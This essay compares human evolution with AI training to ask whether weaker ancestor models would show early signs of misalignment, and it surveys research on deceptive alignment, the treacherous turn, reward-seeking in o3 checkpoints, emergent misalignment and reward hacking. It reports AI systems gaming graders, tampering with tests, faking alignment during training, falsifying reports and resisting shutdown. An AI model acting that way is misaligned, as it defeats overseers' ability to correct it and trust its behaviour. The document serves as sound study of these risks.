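# What counts as a weaker ancestor when human evolution is compared with AI training

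## The argument from human evolution and the meaning of "ancestor"

AI safety researchers use the argument from human evolution to argue that an AI system can end up with goals other than the ones its developers trained it towards. Natural selection favoured organisms whose genes spread. That process produced humans, yet few of them try to spread their genes as such. They want food, sex, company, children and other things that used to go along with spreading genes. People who take the parallel seriously expect that developers will reward one thing, the AI system will learn to pursue another, and the difference may stay hidden until the system is capable enough to do damage.

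The same history might also offer a warning. Humans' ancestors were less capable than humans are. If a gap between what selection rewarded and what those ancestors wanted was already visible, weaker AI systems might show a similar gap while people can still address it. The strength of that inference depends on what counts as the ancestor in AI training, and there are at least five candidates.

### Soares's argument

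Nate Soares presents a much-debated version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He starts with apes, which eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Both habits spread their genes, but apes can't act for that reason because they lack the abstract reasoning needed to see the connection. Some of their descendants later became capable of that reasoning, and could then have chosen their food by calculating what would best spread their genes. Instead they kept eating from hunger and having sex for pleasure, invented condoms, and would fight to keep their enjoyment of good food.

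In a follow-up, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers to imagine being offered a trade: they would lose their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and gain a module that finds safe places with plenty of food more efficiently. Something that cared only about spreading its genes would accept. Soares says he would not, and he expects the same of his readers.

Soares draws a general claim from the ape story, that capabilities "generalize" better than alignment does, meaning that they carry over better to situations unlike those in training. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems at some point begin to work very well far outside the conditions of their training but their alignment does not carry over.

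Soares argues that ability carries over, even when alignment does not, because a system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks. Training therefore pushes it towards general competence, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones the developers had in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that matches the developers' goal on every training case and would differ from it elsewhere.

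Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations before the sharp left turn. The systems pursue objectives that the operators give them in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then, in the sharp left turn, the systems' skills keep improving, but they stop being willing to be shut down. In a footnote, Soares compares this with chimpanzees, which follow human cues more readily than squirrels do. This difference gives no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be likelier than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetics.

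He concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen, so those who are unconvinced now will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. He calls this property inconvenient. It also makes the case depend heavily on the apes and on what one takes them to correspond to.

### Training, targets and proxy drives

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers specify an objective, which scores how well the model does, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights to improve the score. This process of adjustment is called training. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which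 small change to each weight would improve the score on some examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

The target of such a process is whatever it rewards. In AI this is the training objective, and in evolution it is inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short, which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that relatives carry. The writer Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. If one in a hundred of a moth's offspring survives to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the moth's fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene for dark wings raises survival to 1.33 per cent, because birds overlook dark moths on sooty walls, fitness rises to 4. Starting from equal numbers of both types, the dark moths make up almost 90 per cent of the population after seven generations.

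A proxy drive is a motive for something that was correlated with the target during selection or training. The standard example is the taste for sugar. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an older essay by Yudkowsky, describes human taste buds as adapted to near-starvation and foods such as apples and roast rabbit, but now operating in a world with cheap chocolate.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a machine version. Developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and in every training maze the door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn exactly the same score, so training cannot favour one goal over the other. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects.

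The same paper distinguishes three objectives: the one that training rewards, the one that a trained system uses, if any, to pick its actions, and the one that an onlooker would infer from its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without aiming at anything. On this view, plants follow rules of thumb that natural selection gave them, while humans plan towards goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

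Sotala questions the word "target". When soot darkened English cities, selection on peppered moths switched from favouring light wings to favouring dark ones, and it switched back when the air cleared. He argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment, and that the traits themselves are what is selected. Humans were selected to want sex, to want children and to look after them, and mostly they still do. If he is right, an ape's hunger is what selection was for, and there was never a gap between what selection favoured and what the animal wanted, so an ancestor could not have shown signs of one. But the consequences are the same under either description. The same wants now lead to fewer gene copies than they could, and a developer who cares about consequences would still want to know about such a result in advance.

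*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects on different grounds, arguing that intelligence enormously increased human fitness and that there are no ruins of earlier intelligent species that reasoned their way out of reproducing. Measured in gene copies, human success is hard to dispute, and it counts against the idea that humans are a disaster by evolution's standard. But Soares's argument is about what humans were aiming at, and the number of gene copies doesn't show that they were aiming to increase it.

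### Outer and inner loops

Evolution involves change at two speeds. The outer loop is natural selection, which changes the learner between lives. An animal dies with roughly the genes it was born with, and the mix of genes shifts only in the next generation. The inner loop is the learning one animal does during its life.

AI development also has two levels. Developers change the code, data and training method between runs (the outer loop), and gradient descent changes the weights within a run (the inner loop). Yudkowsky, however, uses "outer optimization loop" for both gradient descent and natural selection, which makes the trained network's own thinking the inner part. Someone who pairs gradient descent with natural selection treats a training run as the history of a species, while someone who pairs it with a child's learning treats the run as one life and will look for the ancestors elsewhere.

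### Two kinds of early sign

Did the ancestors of humans show signs of the split? There are two answers, and they point in opposite directions.

A precursor in motive is a proxy drive, such as an ape's hunger, that a weaker system already has while its behaviour still serves the target. A precursor in behaviour is something a weaker system does that visibly works against the target, as when an animal regularly gives up offspring for something it likes better. The apes in Soares's account have precursors in motive, since the drives were there long before any animal had a concept of fitness, but he describes no precursors in behaviour. Whether the apes showed early signs therefore depends on whether a drive counts as a sign or only behaviour against the target does, regardless of what an ape corresponds to in AI.

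Much of the disagreement about early signs comes from confusing how an ancestor behaves with what an observer could work out about its motives. Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, contains an example. Doomimir says that ancestral humans would have looked like good optimisers of fitness. Simplicia replies that aliens who watched those humans and asked how they would behave once they had technology could have predicted an interest in sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. Both can be right, because Doomimir is describing the humans' behaviour and Simplicia is describing what a good observer could have worked out about the motives behind it.

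A precursor in motive by definition doesn't show in ordinary behavior. To detect it, an observer has to change the conditions so that acting on the drive no longer reaches the target, for example by painting the door blue or offering the ape a sweetener with no calories.

Even then the finding has limits, because nearly every animal has proxy drives. Evolutionary psychologists take this for granted. According to a reader's comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced the picture of animals as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s with one of specialised adaptations that track food, mates, offspring and kin. Squirrels get hungry just as apes do, so the aliens could have used hunger to predict what any lineage that became clever enough would still want, but not which lineage would invent condoms, or when.

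Precursors in behaviour can also be hard to recognise, although they seem easier. Sotala points out that people limited the size of their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. This seems to work against fitness, but a parent who abandons one infant in a bad year may raise more surviving children over a lifetime. Sotala himself reads the practice as the evolved motives working normally, since foragers, for whom children are a burden, have small families, and farmers, for whom children are an asset, have large ones. To tell whether such behaviour is a precursor or serves fitness, one would need to know how many surviving children the parent raised over a whole lifetime. Yudkowsky dates the real break very late. He puts the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says that even farming did not bring the break on at once.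 On his dating, anyone watching for misconduct would have seen almost nothing for most of that time.

### What biologists mean by an ancestor

In biology, an ancestor is an earlier population of interbreeding organisms from which later organisms descend. Living chimpanzees are cousins of humans rather than ancestors. Both descend from apes that lived, by common estimates, six or seven million years ago, and chimpanzees have been evolving since the split for as long as humans have. Neanderthals were mostly cousins too. Their line split from that of modern humans more than half a million years ago, but the two groups later interbred, so many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestors and carry a little of their DNA.

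Arguments about AI often use living relatives in place of ancestors, as Soares's footnote does with chimpanzees and squirrels, because fossils do not record motives. Palaeontologists can estimate the real ancestors' brain size, gait and diet from the bones, teeth and eventually stone tools they left, but they have to infer from living relatives that an extinct ape ate out of hunger. Chimpanzees, squirrels and humans all feel hunger, so their common ancestor very probably did too. This inference is about as safe as such inferences get because hunger is so widespread. It is much weaker for a motive that appears in only one living branch.

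AI models can be related in either way. One model's weights may have started as a copy of another's, or two models may share only a developer and a method.

### Why early signs would matter

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can act against its overseers, and then does so. John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), applies the idea to the proposal to test an advanced AI repeatedly in a sealed environment and release it once it has behaved well in every trial. A system that understands the arrangement has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so a hostile system and a friendly one would produce the same test results. Danaher finds it unclear whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, and he compares this reasoning with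 the theological position that no amount of apparently pointless suffering counts against God, who may have reasons beyond human understanding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same core argument, that a system that revealed misaligned goals early would only bring about its own modification or shutdown.

Apes did well on fitness because hunger happened to produce that result, not because they were pretending. Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that begins without pretence. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers while that is the best method it has, then discovers that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. This is closer to the case of the apes, because the AI's motive stays the same and only its options change.

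In both versions, a sign in a weaker system would be very useful. A system with bad goals and little skill at deception might reveal those goals, and its developers could study the fault while they can still retrain the system. Without such a sign, the first clear evidence could come from a system that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky expects many problems to arrive without warning. He takes deliberate deception of the programmers as an example of a problem that appears only at high capability. He suggests guessing, for lack of better information, that it is about average in how early it appears, in which case around half of the problems of superintelligent systems would first appear even later. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but he doubts that they can foresee all the dangerous ones and reproduce them in a form whose solutions carry over, as they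 would have to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recalls an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and exposure, and says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control. This is the ancestor question in practice. The chatbot acted against its developers' wishes, but that does not settle whether it is an ancestor, in the relevant sense, of anything dangerous.

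### Five candidates for the ancestor

A commenter on Soares's post asked him what the biggest differences are between human evolution and building AI, and whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing an intelligence. Any solution to alignment, the commenter argued, will exploit some difference between the two, so pointing at humans in general cannot separate the promising plans from the hopeless ones. One has to say which part of evolution corresponds to which part of AI development. Such a statement is a mapping, and five of them give the ancestor a place:

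- **An earlier checkpoint:** the ancestor is a copy of the same model's weights that developers saved partway through training, and the training run corresponds to evolution.
- **A smaller model:** the ancestor is a model that developers trained by much the same method but with fewer weights, as earlier hominids (the family of great apes and humans) had smaller brains.
- **A previous model generation:** the ancestor is an older release in a developer's series, and the newer release differs from it in code, data or training methods.
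- **An earlier stage of within-lifetime learning:** the training run corresponds to one person's growth from infancy, so a half-trained model takes the place of a child.
- **The same learner with less accumulated culture:** the ancestor is a human with a modern brain and far less to learn from others, a mapping that builds on the observation by Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that in other species death wipes out what each generation has learned.

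## Ancestors as earlier checkpoints of one training run

The most literal of the five mappings treats one training run as the history of a species. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, a generation to one update of the weights, the lineage to the weights as they change over the run, and a hominid to a checkpoint.

Evolution and training both work through small changes that help immediately, regardless of their later effects. An earlier checkpoint is an ancestor of the final model in the strict sense, because the final weights are the checkpoint's weights plus all the later updates, whereas a living chimpanzee is not an ancestor of humans. Researchers can't test how an extinct ape responds to a sweetener, but they can load a checkpoint and compare its behaviour with the final model's in a situation that never came up in training.

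The comparison is less exact in other respects. Selection needs a population whose members differ, while gradient descent usually keeps a single set of weights and calculates how to adjust them. Selection changes genes, and each human brain then learns most of what it knows afresh, while gradient descent changes the trained network directly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to selective breeding instead of natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most obvious difference is the data. They note that hunter-gatherers had to cooperate, compete and find mates, whereas developers train current models to imitate human text and solve artificial problems.

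The comparison of gradient descent with natural selection goes back at least to Hubinger and colleagues. They call gradient descent a "base optimizer", a process that searches for a network that scores well. A trained network that itself searches for actions to serve some goal is a "mesa-optimizer". In their biological example, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. They use this example to explain the terms and, to some extent, to prove that such a split can happen. Their argument about the order in which goals form rests on how gradient descent works.

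### Why shallow drives would come first

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the animal side of the comparison with a squirrel in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to spread its genes would need a brain sophisticated enough to understand that winter is coming, that food will run short, and that an animal must eat to survive and must survive to breed. The squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter long before they could have evolved such a brain, so selection produced a much simpler urge to hide nuts.

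Yudkowsky and Soares give the same explanation for human taste. Genes that linked the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system were far easier to find than genes that encoded a concept of nutrition and tied it to what people like to eat. By the time a lineage is clever enough to understand nutrition, the older wiring is already there. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence built with gradient descent will go through a stage with many shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's, and will inherit a mess of badly aimed goals from it. They call this only one possible route, and they expect any method of growing such a system to run into some kind of complication.

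Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar order from two technical arguments. One concerns how much thinking a goal requires. A creature that cared only about its genes would have to work out how every action affects reproduction. A child, for example, would have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain makes that calculation unnecessary, so the creature can use the effort to make better plans.

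Their other argument is that gradient descent tends to develop a component that is useful by itself before one that needs several others in place, because it adjusts each weight to improve the score given the current state of all the others. A system needs a model of how its actions affect a proxy before it can pursue that proxy. Pursuing the target may also require a model of how the proxy affects the target, which is useless until the first model exists. So a system might become competent at pursuing proxies first and only later, if at all, become aligned with the target.

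On the squirrel account, later stages keep the early drives, whereas Hubinger and colleagues allow that further training may replace them. Training can do this because when a drive lowers the system's score, the next update weakens it. But a drive that never lowers the score during training, like the maze agent's pull towards red things, can survive to the end of the run.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a third course, which they call deceptive alignment. In their toy example, training rewards a system for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the system wants to reach corner B. It plays five rounds, and its weights can change only after each of the first two. If it goes to B at once, training changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three remaining rounds. To play this way, a system would need a goal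 that extends beyond the next update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A system partway to deceptive alignment might pursue both goals at once, or misjudge when it is safe to stop pretending. They expect that state to be unstable, because further training would push the system towards either real alignment or flawless pretence. If they are right, such slips would appear in the middle of a run and then disappear, and their disappearance would not by itself show that the system had become aligned.

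### What an early checkpoint should show

The mapping therefore predicts that precursors in motive should appear in early checkpoints, because shallow drives form first. Precursors in behaviour may not appear in any checkpoint, even the last, until the system meets conditions in which acting on the drive no longer achieves the target.

Experiments on beavers are an example of a test for the first kind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers started plugging holes when they heard running water, but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had made silent. On an ordinary river the sound and the leak occur together, so a beaver seems to want a watertight dam. Experimenters had to separate the two to show that it was responding to the sound.

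The separation can also come from a change inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans very well until it learns where the dirt goes, then stops, even though the room hasn't changed. No test of the earlier robot's cleaning would have revealed the problem, because the good behaviour depended on the mistake. This case is more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from weaker checkpoints, because greater competence is what distinguishes a later checkpoint from an earlier one.

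### Reward-seeking across an OpenAI training run

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a test of the beaver kind on checkpoints of a leading model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a drive it calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores its answers. In one example, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answers 4 because a stray block of data in the prompt exposes a grader that rewards even numbers.

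Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement because models may not treat claims in a prompt as true, and the reasoning a model writes out often does not match what it then does. So the team used synthetic document finetuning, changing the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as though some fact were true.

They trained two copies of each checkpoint. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does. If the first did so 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent (invented figures), the gap would be 50 percentage points in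 the grader's favour. Setting two authorities against each other matters because a model trained only on documents in which graders like comprehensions might use more of them simply from seeing them mentioned, or from predicting that the user would like them too.

The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The run trained the capabilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and included no safety training. The grader gap trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents opposed two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the upward trend only on some coding and alignment tasks.

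The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whether its documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task at any cost. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which grader it had read about.

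There is reasonable evidence that the gap measures what the team says it does. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat for reward. That version's gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, which Redwood judged to have learned the cheating less thoroughly.

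*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports two problems with planting beliefs by training on synthetic documents. The training raised misalignment at the outset, mostly on a test of whether the model disrupts monitoring. It could also make a model appear to hold the desired beliefs while later training still had unpredictable effects on it. These problems matter less when comparing two copies, because both have been through the same kind of training, and Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour directly after planting the beliefs. But they are a reason not to rely on the exact size of any gap.

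This partly supports the checkpoint mapping. As the mapping predicts, the test found a motive that the model's everyday answers could hide. The timing fits less well, because in the squirrel account the drives are present early and later stages inherit them, whereas reward-seeking grew during the run. Anyone who had tested only the early checkpoint for honesty would have seen a small gap and might reasonably have stopped worrying. An "early" checkpoint of this run was also not very primitive, since it had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and could write working code.

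### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Other researchers have tracked misalignment through much shorter runs, in which they fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Some models fine-tuned to write insecure code begin giving violent or power-hungry answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved about eight checkpoints per run. They also trained a twin of each model on secure code. They had the models complete 240 sentences, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. When one sentence opened with what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust, the model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun,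 while its twin wrote that it would end the friendship.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran each of the twelve models twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both were among the largest. Where the effect appeared, it came after the models had learned most of the task. At the last checkpoint where a model was not measurably worse than its twin, it had learned 93 per cent of the task on average, with a range from 75 to 100 per cent. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the twins stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply.

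Schreiber and Goldstein see this as good news, because developers can stop early and keep most of the skill. It is less reassuring as evidence about ancestors, because a checkpoint from step 8 looked fine even though it had learned nearly everything it was being trained to learn. The lack of a measurable decline also doesn't show that there was no decline. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as its secure counterpart, but the early-stopped version of another large model, Qwen3-235B, behaved like the fully trained one. In Qwen3-235B, the tendency was apparently present before it was detectable on the ordinary test, which is what a precursor in motive would look like.

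Misalignment doesn't always begin late. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all twelve became misaligned, and this began when they had learned, on average, only 38.6 per cent of the task. They attribute this to reckless medical advice already being close to the harm that the test measures, which makes learning the task hard to separate from becoming misaligned. The timing also varied among the thirteen coding runs in which truthfulness fell. In eleven, the model learned almost the whole task first, but in the other two its truthfulness fell almost at once, when it had learned none of the task or about 6 per cent of it.

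To examine the order of events more closely, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and mathematical data of varying harmfulness. They tested it every two steps, giving 210 to 281 checkpoints per run, and scored how readily it made things up and how malicious it was. In the medical runs, fabrication rose sharply from step 2, while malice began at steps 14 to 16, 3 or 4 per cent of the way through training.

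Park and colleagues suggest using fabrication as an early warning of malice, and say it leads malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints. The onset steps they report are only about six or seven checkpoints apart, so the larger figure must depend on a different measure of the lead. A bigger problem is that in the mathematical runs, fabrication rose above 60 out of 100 while malice stayed close to zero. A developer who treated fabrication as an early sign of malice would have been wrong in those runs, though right in the medical ones. Park and colleagues also tested only one small model.

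More fundamentally, these fine-tuning runs are weak evidence about ancestors because apes became humans by growing cleverer, whereas a model at step 8 of a fine-tuning run already has nearly all the knowledge it will have at step 40. The training data in these studies is also bad by design, so they show how fast a bad disposition takes hold when training rewards something close to it. Apes were in a different situation, because natural selection never rewarded them for childlessness.

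Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, comes closer. For example, a model might tamper with the tests that its code has to pass. This happens when developers accidentally reward something other than what they wanted. *Shallow Beliefs* introduces an open environment in which anyone can reproduce it. Models that learned to hack there became more misaligned on separate tests, unless the researchers made the tasks harder to cheat on or used "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed. Those comparisons average results from the final checkpoints of four or five runs per condition, so they do not show whether the misalignment appeared with the cheating or later.

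To find a lineage that really starts out simple, one would have to go back to pretraining, and checkpoints from that stage exist. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which abilities appear in open models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with roughly twenty checkpoints each from the first trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training. A comparable study of motives, with a beaver test at each checkpoint, would come much closer to the fossil record of motives that biologists lack.

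### Whether evolution had a fixed target

Developers write down a training objective. If natural selection never had an equivalent, the mapping between ancestors and checkpoints is questionable from the start. Sotala's view leads to this objection because he holds that fitness only measures the strength of selection, and that what selection favours keeps changing. In his example, a few plants in a population of bushes evolve trunks and spread because they shade their neighbours. But trunks take energy, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did, so selection has lowered the population's average fitness.

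Sotala concludes, optimistically, that a model trained to classify pictures should be more likely than any animal to keep doing what its developers selected it for, because they do not switch criteria at random the way evolution does.

In reply, a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell's essay on human success, imagines two genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A takes over, even if the species dies out as a result, and gene B disappears. So selection does have a constant direction, because it always favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. Sotala's trees fit this account, since the genes for trunks spread while the fruit declined.

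Sotala could fairly answer that this is true by definition, because whatever selection favours is bound to become more common. But his contrast with AI is also too sharp. A single stage of reinforcement learning may keep one criterion throughout, but developers commonly train a language model first to predict text, then to give answers that people approve of, then to complete tasks that a program can check. The training criterion therefore changes over a lineage of checkpoints that spans all these stages, much as the traits that selection favours change when the climate does.

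The dispute matters less for early warning than it seems to. Sotala, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects drives to last as intelligence grows, but he disagrees with them about whether to call the result a failure. If drives do last, it is worth finding out what drives an early checkpoint has, no matter who is right about the word "target".

Cannell objects that evolution achieved its objective. He estimates that humans have more than ten thousand times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. The commenter with the two genes replies that total numbers are the wrong measure, and that people plainly fail to maximise the relative frequency of their own genes when they have the chance. Cannell answers that a gene that cut a population from a million to ten but ended up in all ten survivors would have a perfect score on relative frequency, and he thinks selection between groups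 and species works against such genes. The commenter grants that such selection exists but says that selection within the gene pool accounts for the vast majority of the effect, which seems right.

Neither measure helps much with the checkpoint question, since we can't tell a checkpoint's motives from its score. A more useful point in the same discussion is that selection hasn't stopped. Another commenter notes that women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, above the 2.1 usually quoted for a stable population, and that groups with few children will give way to groups with more. On this view, humans are a checkpoint in the middle of a run, and later updates will correct the fault. The reply there is that the correction takes many generations, while technology and culture change much faster. AI developers are better placed than nature to make corrections. Pope argues in *My objections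 to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise a model for conduct they do not want. But they have to see the conduct first, and they can correct it only while they still control the training.

### Concepts before drives

Animals evolved hunger hundreds of millions of years before humans had the concept of fitness. For language models, the order is largely reversed. Pretraining gives a model human ideas about honesty, harm, helpfulness and many other things before reinforcement learning does much to shape what the model pursues.

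Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made this case in a talk in December 2025. The creatures that natural selection worked on did not necessarily have a concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive, whereas AI systems will plausibly have human concepts available to them. He thinks the characters that current models adopt already track notions such as good and bad. He adds that fairly reasonable assistants have not been very hard to produce. He argues that people who took the erratic behaviour of Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence of alien motives should also count the later chatbots that behaved well. He still finds it plausible that AI motives will turn out strange, and he showed his audience passages of model reasoning that would unsettle most people.

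Hubinger and colleagues noticed part of this difference in 2019. Early humans could not have inferred from anything they saw or heard that DNA exists. For humans to care about their genes, the genome would have had to encode the whole idea, and it can carry only limited information. A taste for sweet food takes far less space to encode because the tongue supplies the information. This reason to expect proxies is weaker for a system that learns from plentiful information about the target, as a language model does.

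It doesn't go away, because having a concept is different from wanting what it describes. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that has adopted the target as its own goal from one that only knows what the target is, and they note that a system can gain information through training itself and still hold it only as knowledge. Most adults who have taken a biology course understand fitness well enough, but few have more children because of it. A defender of Carlsmith's view can reply that those adults had their drives before they took the course, and that the order is reversed in language models.

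The harder problem is that several human concepts fit the same training data. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast doing what is helpful with doing whatever makes people say it was helpful. A pretrained model has both concepts, and the ratings people give in training often cannot distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that when the two conflict, current models have mostly learned to do what gets approval.

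The o3 result looks like a case of this. To change its behaviour according to what a grader rewards, a model needs the concept of a grader, which it has from pretraining. In this the late checkpoints differed from squirrels, which act on an urge without any idea of its purpose. The model aimed at something very close to the target itself, which no ape ever did, but that target, the score, is not what the developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

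The evolutionary argument requires an ancestor with drives of its own and no concept of what shaped them, and the training of a language model may have no good counterpart. A checkpoint from early in pretraining lacks the concepts, but it does little except predict text, and it's hard to say what drives it has. By the time reinforcement learning has given the model something like motives, it already has the concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to flattery, which they describe as a basic impulse much like the squirrel's urge to hide nuts, and which developed in models that could have explained why flattery is bad for people. That is a fair reply for flattery, but it means that shallow drives can form in a system that already understands a great deal about its situation. If a checkpoint has the concept of a test, its behavior can't be taken at face value the way an ape's can.

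## Ancestors as smaller models

Developers often release models in families, with several sizes trained using much the same methods and data. This mapping treats the small members of a family as the smaller-brained relatives of the large ones. Brain size corresponds to parameter count, the number of weights in a model. The question about early signs is then whether a model with 4 billion weights already shows a weaker form of the problems in a model with 400 billion.

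The idea is appealing partly because small models are cheap. A university group can train one dozens of times and run experiments on it that would be very expensive on a leading system.

### Brain sizes and neuron counts

Australopithecus, a group of upright African apes, lived between about four and two million years ago. By common estimates, its braincase held around 450 cubic centimetres, a little more than a chimpanzee's. The braincase of Homo erectus, which appeared almost two million years ago, held roughly 600 to 1,200. Neanderthals averaged around 1,450, and people today average about 1,350.

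Brain volume is a rough measure because neurons vary in size and packing density. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that little about the human brain needs explaining beyond its total number of neurons. Her group's *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass, and the share of neurons in the cerebral cortex, expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. It also suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that holds neuron numbers down in the other great apes. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* sums up her conclusion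 as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Primates pack many neurons into a given volume, so they can add more without the brain becoming impossibly large.

If Herculano-Houzel is right, a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's roughly as a large model differs from a small one of the same design, which fits well with treating ancestors as smaller models.

But a total neuron count can also mislead if most of the neurons are outside the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had fewer than 6 billion, whereas *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at 16 billion. The threefold figure also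 doesn't carry over exactly to AI, because a weight is more like a connection between neurons than like a neuron.

### The hominid variation argument

Yudkowsky uses the closeness of humans and chimpanzees to argue that AI capability could jump. He makes versions of this argument, sometimes called the hominid variation argument, in *Surprised by Brains* and *Intelligence Explosion Economics*. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and their brains are built on the same plan, yet humans have spread over the planet while chimpanzees live in a few African forests. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to intelligence. Selection had been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years, because better brains helped animals reproduce, and then a modest further change brought an enormous gain in power. If AI development resembles this process, a modest increase in scale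 might bring a similar gain.

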